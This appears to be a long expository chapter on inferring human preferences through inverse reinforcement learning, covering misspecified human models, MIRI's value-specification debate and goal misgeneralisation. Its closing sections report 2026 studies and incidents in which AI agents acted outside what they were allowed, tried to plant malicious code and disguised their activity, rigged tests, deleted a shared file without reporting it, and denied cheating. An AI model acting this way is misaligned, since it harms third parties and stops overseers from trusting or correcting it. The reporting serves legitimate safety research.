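Some researchers have recently studied what a machine can still learn under assumptions weaker than perfect rationality. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still discovering what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. Under one of their assumptions, the viewer only has to learn well enough for the average loss per choice to shrink towards zero. The machine can then make good choices just by copying the viewer's previous choice. If the viewer's total loss after T choices is at most √T, the machine loses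 at most 101 over 10,000 choices by copying.

But the machine may never learn the rest of the reward function. A viewer who has settled on thrillers may never show whether they prefer comedies to westerns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any inference method, there is a viewer of this kind for whom the method's average error about the full reward function never shrinks to zero. If the viewer's choices instead become Boltzmann rational over time, they keep trying everything, and a machine that knows β can eventually infer from the frequencies how much they like each option. Someone who makes mistakes of a known kind therefore reveals more about their preferences than someone who has learned to avoid them.

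Beliefs can be as hard to identify as preferences. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI's goal is known, that it acts optimally, and that it correctly understands what its actions do in the environment where people have observed it. In their example, a medical AI that chooses between two treatments meets new patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier evidence equally well. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%, while in the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. Observers can't tell which model the AI uses, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

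Bellot and colleagues also derive the exact condition under which observers can rule out a decision in a new situation. The condition is easier to meet if similar situations were common in the earlier data. Ruling out decisions could still provide useful safety guarantees, since it may be enough to know that an AI won't take one particular dangerous action. But they prove that behaviour alone can't show whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

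Another approach is to state how bad each person's decisions might be without saying why. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give every demonstrator a limit on how much value they lose compared with the best policy. Suppose two people carrying sandwiches both get a reward of 10 for arriving and the same unknown penalty c for crossing the lawn. One crosses the lawn and loses at most 0.5 by doing so, so c is at most 1.4. The other takes the path and loses at most 0.3, so c is at least 0.6. Neither person has to act optimally, and each further demonstrator can narrow the range.

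Kim and colleagues prove that enough varied demonstrators can identify the reward functions under which the best policy is optimal, even if none comes close to that policy. The normative assumption here is the stated limit on how much value each demonstrator loses. A strict limit can exclude the sign-flipped explanation, because someone who wanted to lose at chess but kept winning would be losing far more value than the limit allows. A limit that is too strict can also exclude the true reward function. If c were really 2, the person on the lawn would be losing 1.1, and the inferred range would be wrong.

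A machine doesn't have to pick one value from such a range. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, have it choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all reward functions that fit the evidence. With c between 0.6 and 1.4, always taking the path loses at most 0.3 and always crossing the lawn loses at most 0.5, so a robot that must commit to one route should take the path. That option's worst-case loss measures how uninformative the evidence is for the decision. If it is small, the machine can act without knowing exactly what the person wants. If the machine assumes nothing about the person's rationality, every reward function fits the evidence, and the worst-case loss is at least half the maximum.

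## What happens when the model of the human is wrong

Suppose someone wants to eat well, but at lunch they take a doughnut three days in four and a salad on the fourth. A machine that uses the Boltzmann formula assumes that β is 2 and starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the doughnut is worth 1 more to this person than the salad, or 1 less. Every doughnut multiplies the odds that the person prefers doughnuts by e², about 7.4, and every salad divides them by the same amount. After four days the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so the machine is 98% sure that the person prefers doughnuts. After eight days of the same pattern it is 99.97% sure.

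This is misspecification, in which no candidate in the learner's assumed model is true. A careful learner stays unsure under non-identifiability, but here more data make the learner more confident in a wrong answer. Good predictions don't expose the error either, because if the machine also estimates the size of the gap, a gap of 0.55 in favour of doughnuts reproduces the three-to-one pattern exactly. In a 2017 post on IRL, Steinhardt and Evans warned more generally that machine learning is good at matching the signals it observes but offers much less help in inferring the values of variables that nobody observes. What the person wants is such a variable, since the machine observes only their lunches.

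The error also weakens the case for deference, because a robot that is wrongly 99.97% sure expects to learn almost nothing from an objection.

### Temptation and false beliefs

One remedy is to include the bias in the human model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k at 1 per day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the person takes $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind when day 30 arrives.

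The doughnut eater could be like this. Suppose a doughnut gives 3 at once and −3 one step later, while a salad gives nothing at once and 1 a step later. In total the salad is better by 1. With k at 1, the discounted values are

- at the counter: doughnut 3 − 3/2 = 1.5, salad 1/2 = 0.5
- three steps earlier: doughnut 3/4 − 3/5 = 0.15, salad 1/5 = 0.2

The person sets out for a salad but wants the doughnut when they arrive. If β is about 1.1, they take the doughnut three days in four.

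We can't tell from the lunches alone whether this explanation is right, but other behaviour can help. In the street map that Evans and colleagues used, a person can walk to a vegetarian café by a short route that passes a doughnut shop or by a longer one that avoids it. The longer route makes little sense for someone who prefers doughnuts, but it suits someone who expects to be tempted. Over three trips, a simulated person got doughnuts twice and took the longer route to the café once. The bias-aware model assigned a probability of 0.59 to this person preferring the café. A model without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise.

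Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the café. This is barely a majority, given the margin of error of 7 points. The result shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but it doesn't show that either set of inferences is correct.

A person's false beliefs can mislead a learner in the same way. Someone who walks towards a closed noodle shop before settling for the café may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. When 71 people wrote their own explanations of two such walks, the three most common kinds of explanation for each walk were also the three that the model rated highest.

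### Options the person never considered

A human model also assumes which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper pack beside it. The purchase is no evidence of preference, because the shopper saw only one option. But a robot that assumes they compared both packs, with a value gap of 1 and β at 2, becomes 88% sure that they prefer the expensive one.

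Freedman and colleagues simulated this type of error on four grids containing lava and a goal. The simulated person picked the best route from one set, while the robot assumed the person had picked from a different set. They ran 24 cases for each of five kinds of mismatch. The median regret was zero for every kind, so most of the mistakes didn't change what the robot did. One kind did far more damage, with a mean regret of 2.06 and a worst case of 24.7, while the other kinds had mean regrets of 0.23 or less. In the more damaging kind, each set contained routes that the other lacked, and the best route was only in the set the robot assumed.

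A person with only bad options picks the least bad one, so a robot that wrongly assumes the person had better options can misread the choice. In one case, the person chose between two long routes through lava. The robot assumed that several shorter routes with less lava were also available, so it concluded that the person wanted long walks and lava, the opposite of the truth.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large set of assumed options, since this makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely. That seems a sensible way to guard against reversals like the one in the lava example, but it doesn't help in the peanut example, where the robot went wrong by including an option the shopper hadn't seen.

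### How much error each human model tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out exactly how wrong the standard human models can be before the conclusions drawn from them fail, which these examples don't show. It considers a learner with unlimited data that finds a reward function which, under the learner's assumed model, produces the observed behaviour. The assumed model is robust to an error if this reward function is still equivalent to the true one. Equivalence can mean that both have the same best policies or, more strictly, that both rank all policies in the same order.

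| Assumed human model | The learner finds the right best policies if | The learner finds the right ranking of all policies if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | the person takes all the optimal actions and no others | no condition is enough |
| Boltzmann rational | the person's likeliest actions in each state are exactly the best ones | the person is Boltzmann rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple condition is known | the person maximises causal entropy, with any weight on randomness |

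Boltzmann rationality is the least restrictive of the three, since it allows almost any pattern of mistakes as long as the best action remains the most common. The doughnut eater breaks this condition by choosing the worse action more often. Any bias that makes a worse action the most common will mislead the learner, however many days it watches.

The table also shows that, with unlimited data and nothing else fixing the scale of the inferred rewards, a wrong β does no harm on its own because it changes only that scale. The sandwich example doesn't meet the second condition, because the assumed reward of 10 for arriving fixed the scale.

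Errors in the discount factor γ or the transition probabilities are much more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions, and that the same is true for transition probabilities. Two reward functions 0.5 apart have little in common. Both results cover all three standard models and most others that anyone is likely to propose.

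Suppose the sandwich robot's owner has a true lawn penalty of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, but the robot assumes the discount factor is 0.91. A second reward function is the same as the owner's except that it adds 910 for stepping onto the lawn and subtracts 1,000 for stepping off a move later. At 0.91 this is potential shaping, so the two changes cancel and the robot can't distinguish the functions by watching the owner. At the owner's real discount factor, the 1,000 is discounted to 900, so the changes add 10 to the shortcut's value. This raises it from 7 to 17, above the path's 8.1.

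The same construction works with transition probabilities. Suppose an action has two outcomes, and the robot's model assigns them equal probability. Rewards of 1,000 for one and −1,000 for the other then add nothing to the expected reward the robot calculates. If the real probabilities are 49% and 51%, respectively, these rewards lower the true expected reward by 20.

Few people have preferences like these, with enormous rewards that almost exactly cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that designers might avoid the results by excluding such reward functions from the candidates. It is hard to do this without also excluding the true reward function.

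A further theorem shows that in any model where behaviour varies smoothly with reward, a slight change in the observed policy can lead to a large change in the inferred reward. When β is 2, someone who values one option 0.001 above another picks it 50.05% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.95% of the time. Their behaviour is nearly the same, but the distance measure treats their rewards as far apart because their rankings are reversed and it ignores how strong a preference is. This seems less alarming than the results about γ, since a person who is nearly indifferent loses little if a machine gets the direction of their preference wrong.

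### When the damage stays proportionate

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They asked whether a small error in the human model, measured by KL divergence, implies a small error in the inferred θ.

In the worst case, a small error in the model of the human can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any finite set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, whatever their reward function, yet leads the learner to a reward parameter θ far from the true one. The squared error is more than half the largest possible. This person departs from the model only at the exact angles that appear in the data. Those angles are a negligible share of all angles, so the model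 remains a close match overall, but they are all the learner sees. Real people are unlikely to deviate at exactly the recorded points.

Hong and colleagues then identified a condition that rules such cases out. The logarithm of each action's probability must be strongly concave in θ, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere at some minimum rate c. Roughly, once an increase in a reward has made an action less attractive, a further increase must not make it attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

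average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

Halving the error in the human model then halves the bound on the error in the reward.

On this measure, the model's error in the doughnut example is large, so the failure isn't a case of a small error having large consequences. Given the person's true preferences, the Boltzmann model predicts a doughnut 12% of the time, but the real figure is 75%. The divergence is about 1.06, compared with about 0.006 for a model that predicted 70%.

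Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. The bound grows in proportion to the error in the discount factor, but it can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of up to 10 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, it allows a divergence of 44, far worse than the doughnut case.

Their experiments were more encouraging than the bound. In three small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the role of chance or cared too little about the future. In the video game Lunar Lander, simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines or were still learning to fly. In each case, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the error in the model. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the learner's model changed from a near-perfect pilot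 to one more like these players, its estimate of where they wanted to land steadily improved.

Both sets of theorems are correct, and they differ mainly in which reward functions the learner may consider. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including those with huge rewards that cancel. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward function, and in their experiments the learner had to find a single number, such as the position of a landing pad. Their more hopeful result is the better guide for a narrow task with a few known features. A machine learning human values in general needs a very broad set of candidates to include the true reward function, so it is closer to Skalse and Abate's setting, where there is no guarantee that small errors in the model of the human have small effects.

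### Biased people can be easier to read

*Human irrationality* used the example of an optimist near a dangerous hole to show how a known bias can reveal a preference. It also tested how common this is, using simulated people because inferences about a real person can't be checked against a known reward function. The simulations covered eight departures from perfect rationality, including random mistakes, optimism, loss aversion and several forms of short-sightedness. In 20 randomly generated environments, each with 64 candidate reward functions, a learner that knew the exact bias watched 30 actions at a time. For every departure except loss aversion, there was some strength at which the learner learned more than it could have from a perfectly rational person.

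In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic. There were four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver valued speed. The table shows the typical probability that the learner gave to the true reward function, converted from the scores in *Human irrationality*.

| Steps the driver planned ahead | Probability given to the true reward function |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
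| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

The most far-sighted driver merged between two cars whichever of the four reward functions it had, so its behavior revealed nothing about the reward, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged, except when they cared a lot about speed, when they left the road to overtake.

These gains require the learner to know the bias. When it treated biased people as Boltzmann rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In many cases, though, the learner only needed to get the type of bias right, not its strength. A learner that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This supports the effort to catalogue human biases, but each simulated person had only one bias, while real people have many at once, including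 some that psychologists haven't described.

### Assistants trained with the wrong partner

An assistant with a wrong model of the human performs worse even when it knows the goal, because it has to predict what its partner will do. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish for 20 points. Both players know the reward, so any failure comes from poor coordination.

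Programs that learn by playing against copies of themselves have beaten experts at Go and other competitive games, but Carroll and colleagues explain why this success needn't carry over to cooperative games. In a competitive game, a program can safely plan for a perfect opponent, because the opponent's mistakes can only help it. In their example, the program plans for 3 points and gets 7. In a cooperative game, it aims for an outcome worth 8 that depends on its partner's best move, and gets 1 when the partner does something else.

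The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used half the recordings to train a model of human play, and the other half to train a separate model that stood in for a person during testing. Assistants trained with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies. With the simulated person they did much worse, and struggled to match a program that imitated people. An assistant trained with the human model did better than both. It also did better with real people in most of the kitchens, though by a smaller margin.

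Carroll and colleagues found that how an assistant uses its model also matters. A program that planned its moves did well with the exact model of its partner. With a model learned from different recordings, it could do very badly, because the two cooks blocked each other and neither gave way. Reinforcement learning worked better with the same imperfect model.

This result bears directly on assistance games such as AssistanceZero's, where the robot's policy is optimal only if the human plays the matching one.

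*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared learned models of Overcooked players with the original recordings of those players and found that the models didn't cover the full range of human play. An assistant can therefore do well in tests with simulated partners and still meet real players whose habits are new to it. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains assistants with a generative model of many possible partners, which can combine simulated players with a small amount of human data.

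### Learning the link from behaviour to reward

Designers could avoid choosing a human model at all. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on examples of behaviour for which the reward is already known. The network takes a set of recorded movements and a state of the world, and predicts the reward of that state. Because it doesn't represent how the person plans, it can also use behaviour that isn't an attempt at the task, such as a gesture.

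With enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the network's predictions provably approach the best possible predictions from the behaviour. If the behaviour leaves two reward functions equally likely, the network predicts their average.

The tests used a simulated robot arm. In the hardest task, the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a target, but the demonstrations only showed reaching towards the target without picking anything up. A policy trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the target on average, and one trained on the true rewards covered 90%. Three standard methods that learn from demonstrations made no progress. The method also worked with demonstrators who consistently reached for the wrong place, because the network can learn to reverse a consistent error. A version of the method scored almost perfectly with all 12 of the simulated people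 whose biases earlier researchers had tried to learn.

This is strong evidence that supervised learning can handle biases that no designer has described, but it needed a lot of supervision. The main tests used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In a version of the carrying task with misleading demonstrations, cutting the supervision to 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task reduced the distance covered from 78% to 2%. When the labelled states left gaps, the network sometimes inferred rewards that a policy could exploit.

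Schwarzer and colleagues also assume that the people the machine will serve behave like those in the training data. A network trained on people who eat what they like would infer that the doughnut eater prefers doughnuts, with the same misplaced confidence as the Boltzmann formula. To prevent this, someone would have to add examples of people who give in to temptation to the training data and label salad as their true preference. Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumption would then enter through the labels.

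### People without a reward function

All these methods assume that some fixed θ lies behind the behaviour, but the doughnut eater casts doubt on this. They prefer the salad from three steps away and the doughnut at the counter. No reward function with a constant discount factor produces both rankings, because constant discounting shrinks both options by the same proportion as they move further away. To say what this person really wants, a designer has to pick a point of view. Evans and colleagues picked the undiscounted total. That seems right for doughnuts, but less obviously so for someone who always plans to spend the evening working and always ends up with friends.

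Another problem is that some options may not be comparable. Suppose someone is choosing between becoming a nurse and becoming a musician, and neither career seems better to them. Then the musician's salary rises slightly, and they still can't decide. If the careers had been exactly equal in value, the rise would have made music the better choice. So for this person neither career is better, but they aren't equal either, and no pair of numbers can represent that. In some hard choices the person may have a preference they haven't discovered yet, but their behaviour doesn't establish this, so it would have to be assumed.

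*The Specification Trap* applies the same objection to values in general, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. On this view, there are no correct weights for a machine to discover, and assuming that people have a utility function is itself a claim about what values are like. This difficulty arises even within one person, and a single reward model also hides disagreements between people.

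Engineers can respond by keeping several rankings and discarding only the options that are worse on all of them. The paper objects that this postpones the problem, because the machine must eventually do one thing. It then has to weight the rankings, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking about every decision is impractical. This objection seems too strong. An arbitrary choice between two good lunches harms nobody, and a machine could save its questions for cases like the choice of career, where the rankings disagree and much depends on the answer.

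The argument about change in *The Specification Trap* is harder to answer. Suppose a machine learns to get people's consent before it acts, when consent means explicit approval. Later, people come to trust the machine so much that they approve things they would once have refused. Explicit approval is then no longer the same as uninfluenced approval, and the training data contain nothing about the difference because the machine's own presence created it. *The Specification Trap* attributes the danger to closure, the point at which a specification stops changing in response to the people it governs, and counts assistance games among the methods at risk. That is only partly fair, because a robot in an assistance game keeps revising its beliefs about θ, even though θ itself and the list of candidates for it stay fixed.

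Defenders of IRL reply more simply that a reward function need only be a useful summary of what someone does. The Google Maps model recommends better routes, though nobody supposes that drivers have its 360 million parameters in their heads. Skalse and Abate accept part of this. They write that when engineers use IRL to teach a machine a skill, it isn't fundamentally important whether the inferred reward matches the demonstrator's intentions.

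The reply works as long as the machine uses the summary for a task close to the behaviour it summarises. A gap of 0.55 in favour of doughnuts describes the lunches perfectly. A canteen could use it to decide how many doughnuts to bake, but a machine that used it to stock this person's fridge would buy the food they are trying to avoid.

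## Knowing what people value and acting on it

Language models can discuss ethical questions sensibly, and they usually do what people mean even when the instructions are loosely worded. Some critics think this refutes MIRI, which they remember predicting that machines would fail to grasp human values. Judging this requires separating three claims:

- Human values are too complex for programmers to write down.
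- A machine would fail to understand human values.
- A machine that understands human values need not pursue them.

### What MIRI claimed in 2014 and 2015

Soares and Fallenstein thought values were too complex to write down. They considered a full machine-readable statement of the operators' intentions "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". Their example is a superintelligent machine that tries to cure cancer by kidnapping people for experiments. Its makers may have meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but what counts as bad depends on culture and shared knowledge.

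They also claimed that understanding is not enough, and supported this with a comparison to human evolution. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because sex leads to reproduction, but people who learn this keep the desires they already had and don't conclude that contraception is wrong. Soares repeated the comparison in 2015 and drew the same lesson, that a machine able to work out its makers' intentions must also be built to pursue them.

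The comparison shows only that an agent can understand a goal without pursuing it. Developers can tell a model what they want and retrain it when it misbehaves, but natural selection involves no instruction and can't correct a person's desires halfway through life. The example is therefore weak evidence about how often developers will fail.

Neither text claims that an advanced machine would fail to understand people. Soares and Fallenstein thought a machine could work out, without detailed knowledge of psychology, that people care more about whether human-shaped things are really human than about a breeze. But Soares expected a machine that learned from labelled outcomes to make crude mistakes in rating them, such as scoring smiling animatronics highly. Bostrom worried that a machine might be unable to represent human values until it was intelligent enough to resist having its goals changed,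 which would be too late for programmers to make use of its knowledge.

### The dispute over GPT-4

Language models know a good deal about what people value, and they arrived well before superintelligence. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI should therefore consider alignment easier than it once had. He accepted that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. His argument was about "value identification", which he defined as specifying an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does.

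A machine that merely understands values doesn't supply such a function, because it might lie or refuse to answer. But GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions in plain text. Barnett expected its successors, which would also handle images and other inputs, to serve as an adequate "human value function". He left open whether anyone could make an AI care about maximising that function.

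As evidence that MIRI had considered this part difficult, Barnett cited a parable by Yudkowsky in which a person wishes for a genie to move their mother further from a building, and the genie throws her out of it. He also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed Mickey Mouse telling an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, after which the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI and explained that the objective Mickey gave the broom left out other things Mickey cared about.

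Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said MIRI had always been concerned with getting human values into an AI's preferences, which is different from getting them into its predictions. On this view, complexity still matters because a complicated goal is harder to instil than a simple one. He compared good predictions to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, because they help but don't address the main difficulty.

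Soares replied that the hard part of specifying values had always been to find concepts that remain good when a powerful machine optimises for them, rather than to get a machine to recognise that it should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Suppose a model judges plans as people would, except for one bad plan in every 10,000, which it rates above all the others. A machine that picks the best-rated of 100 random plans will choose a bad one about 1% of the time, while one that picks from 100,000 will almost always choose a bad one. This is the same problem as the over-optimisation of reward models, and a model that answers everyday questions well can still have it.

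Rob Bensinger, a colleague of theirs at MIRI, questioned what GPT-4 added, arguing that programmers could already write a short program that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers what is good. Other commenters thought the analogy failed because a person on the telephone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can be built into the machine and consulted on every decision. They have a point, since developers already use automated judges to score much of the training of new models, but the advice helps only if the machine acts on it.

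Barnett objected that these replies answered a claim he hadn't made. He quoted MIRI's page on fully updated deference, which says that a function that maps a complete physical description of the universe to its true value would probably solve "the whole problem". A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated the argument. He wrote that around 2015, people in the field expected an AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal rigidly and literally. Language models usually follow the user's intention instead, so he considered this worry misguided for them.

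The early texts support part of each position. Barnett is right that MIRI treated specifying values as a hard, unsolved problem. Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "is no easy task". However, he gave two reasons that GPT-4's answers don't address. The method has to keep working when the machine changes its model of the world, and the machine might manipulate the operator. The function on MIRI's page also takes a physical description of the universe as its input, while GPT-4 mostly evaluates descriptions in words. If a machine has abandoned the operator's friend and reports that the friend is safe, a language model that reads the report will rate the outcome as good.

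Yudkowsky's statement that MIRI always meant preferences is harder to check, because Soares's design doesn't separate preferences from knowledge of values. The machine uses the same ratings to represent what it has learned about value and to decide what to do, so a mistake about animatronics is a mistake in both its knowledge and its preferences. In a language model, the two can differ. It can call a plan terrible when asked and still carry it out to finish a task.

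Soares claims that the main difficulty is getting a machine to pursue any chosen goal at all. This fits the 2014 agenda, which devotes most of its pages to making that pursuit reliable. But his 2015 paper describes value learning as the component that "could enable success", so he can't have considered it minor.

In a reply that Barnett quotes, one of the MIRI writers conceded that, like Yudkowsky, they had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 before it could match people in general science. Yudkowsky said the central role of language models slightly raised his estimate of the chance of success, but the opacity of deep learning lowered it by much more.

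Language models have therefore acquired usable knowledge of human values before superintelligence, contrary to what was expected. With them, people mostly don't need to write values down by hand for everyday tasks. But language models don't refute the claim, explicit in both early texts, that a machine can understand values without pursuing them.

### Correct rewards and the wrong goal

Even if developers train a model using a reward function that evaluates outcomes well, the model may learn a different goal. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

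A model can know what people value without acting on it, because training reinforces actions regardless of the goal behind them. If two goals lead to the same actions in every training situation, they earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the intended one. Which goal the model learns then depends on other factors, such as which is simpler for the network to represent.

For example, the sandwich robot's designers reward it correctly, with 10 for arriving and −2 for stepping on the lawn. The path is red brick throughout training, so a robot that avoids grass and a robot that follows red brick take the same route and earn the same return of 8.1. The owner then repaves the path in grey and lays the old bricks as stepping stones across the lawn. The robot that follows red brick now crosses the lawn. Under the correct reward function, this route earns only 7, but the lower return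 no longer changes the robot's behaviour because training has ended.

The CoinRun agents of 2021 failed in this way, although the reward for reaching the coin was correct. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents could still navigate the levels, but they ran to the end, where the coin used to be, instead of seeking the coin. This differs from reward hacking because the agents also did badly as measured by the reward function.

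Soares described an early form of the problem in 2015. In his example, a machine learns to value animatronics even though all the labels on happy and suffering people are correct.

In the discussion of Barnett's post, Bensinger argued that this kind of error affects goals more than beliefs, because "reality bites back" when beliefs are false. A machine that reasons badly about chemistry will probably do badly at many other tasks, so training on any of them tends to correct the flaw, but a machine with worse morals needn't be any worse at astrophysics. Bensinger imagined developers training an AI to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. The AI might acquire the goal of calculating digits of pi, together with the belief that making diamonds is the best way to do this, and it would then earn as much reward as an AI that really wanted diamonds.

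A commenter called 1a3orn answered that developers can make training penalize bad values too. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, bad conduct lowers a model's reward as much as false beliefs do. The feedback also becomes more detailed as the model improves. For example, a model that has learned never to lie would lose reward for telling the truth to Nazis, and so would learn the exception.

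This answer explains well why language models behave as people intend in familiar situations. It doesn't rule out the AI that wants digits of pi, because that AI would learn the same exceptions as a means to its own end. Bensinger's example shows that such an AI would earn the same rewards as the intended one, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce it.

Later research on language models has found that bad conduct learned in one setting can spread to others. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that corrupting 1–5% of a model's training data was enough to make it dishonest in other domains. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. These findings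 make it more plausible that good conduct can spread in the same way. They aren't examples of correct rewards producing the wrong goal, because the training was flawed in both cases.

### Judgement and conduct in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came across a gap between AI agents' judgement and their conduct during routine tests of hacking ability in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet, and some of their safety filters were off. Willison quotes the technical report, which records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges.

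In the most serious case, which Christiano described in Toronto, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that when someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

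A possible excuse for the model is that it thought the maintainer was part of a simulation. According to the technical report, it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't lower the rate of attacks. When the researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful.

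A model's answer to a separate question doesn't show that it considered the harm while it was attacking. People also condemn things in the abstract that they do under pressure. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* gives evidence from within a single task. It tested four leading models on a simple sorting task in 24 scenarios that varied the threats to the model, the difficulty of the task and whether the instructions forbade cheating. When the task was impossible, the models often rigged the tests, even if the instructions explicitly forbade it. They often said while doing so that they were taking a dishonest route, so a failure to recognise the dishonesty can't explain those cases.

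Models also cheat on more ordinary work, some far more often than others. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting this.

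| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Differences in training are a more likely cause of this range than differences in moral knowledge. Any of these models could presumably classify deleting another team's file without asking as wrong, yet the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. The rates for Google's two models differ by a factor of nearly eight.

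AISI reached a similar view in an earlier study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In *最新安全评估报告*, 茄子 (2026) gives the cheating rates for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each. They ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI attributed the cheating largely to developers' particular training techniques, including alignment training, and not just to the models' capability.

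Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models wouldn't admit to cheating when asked. Reading the models' written reasoning didn't expose all of the cheating either. This matters for Barnett's argument because his value function is useful only if the model answers honestly. Models that misreport their own conduct may still judge other people's plans reliably, but the misreporting is a reason not to let models judge their own work.

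### What conduct can show about values

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett is more optimistic. He grants that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, or might be lying about its motives. But he finds it more plausible that alignment generalises well, as many other properties of machine learning models do. He adds that smarter systems may still be harder to align, though he thinks GPT-4 provides some evidence for optimism.

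Good behavior in everyday use is some evidence that training on examples of good conduct doesn't usually produce unrelated goals, since models there have little reason to suspect a test. The 2026 evidence also includes improvements. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic examined four other security incidents and found that Mythos 5 was an outlier, performing poorly on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness. The company couldn't find a single cause, but biased reasoning had declined across its released models over time. The lowest rates in Gray Swan's tests suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating without first settling what it means for a model to care about something.

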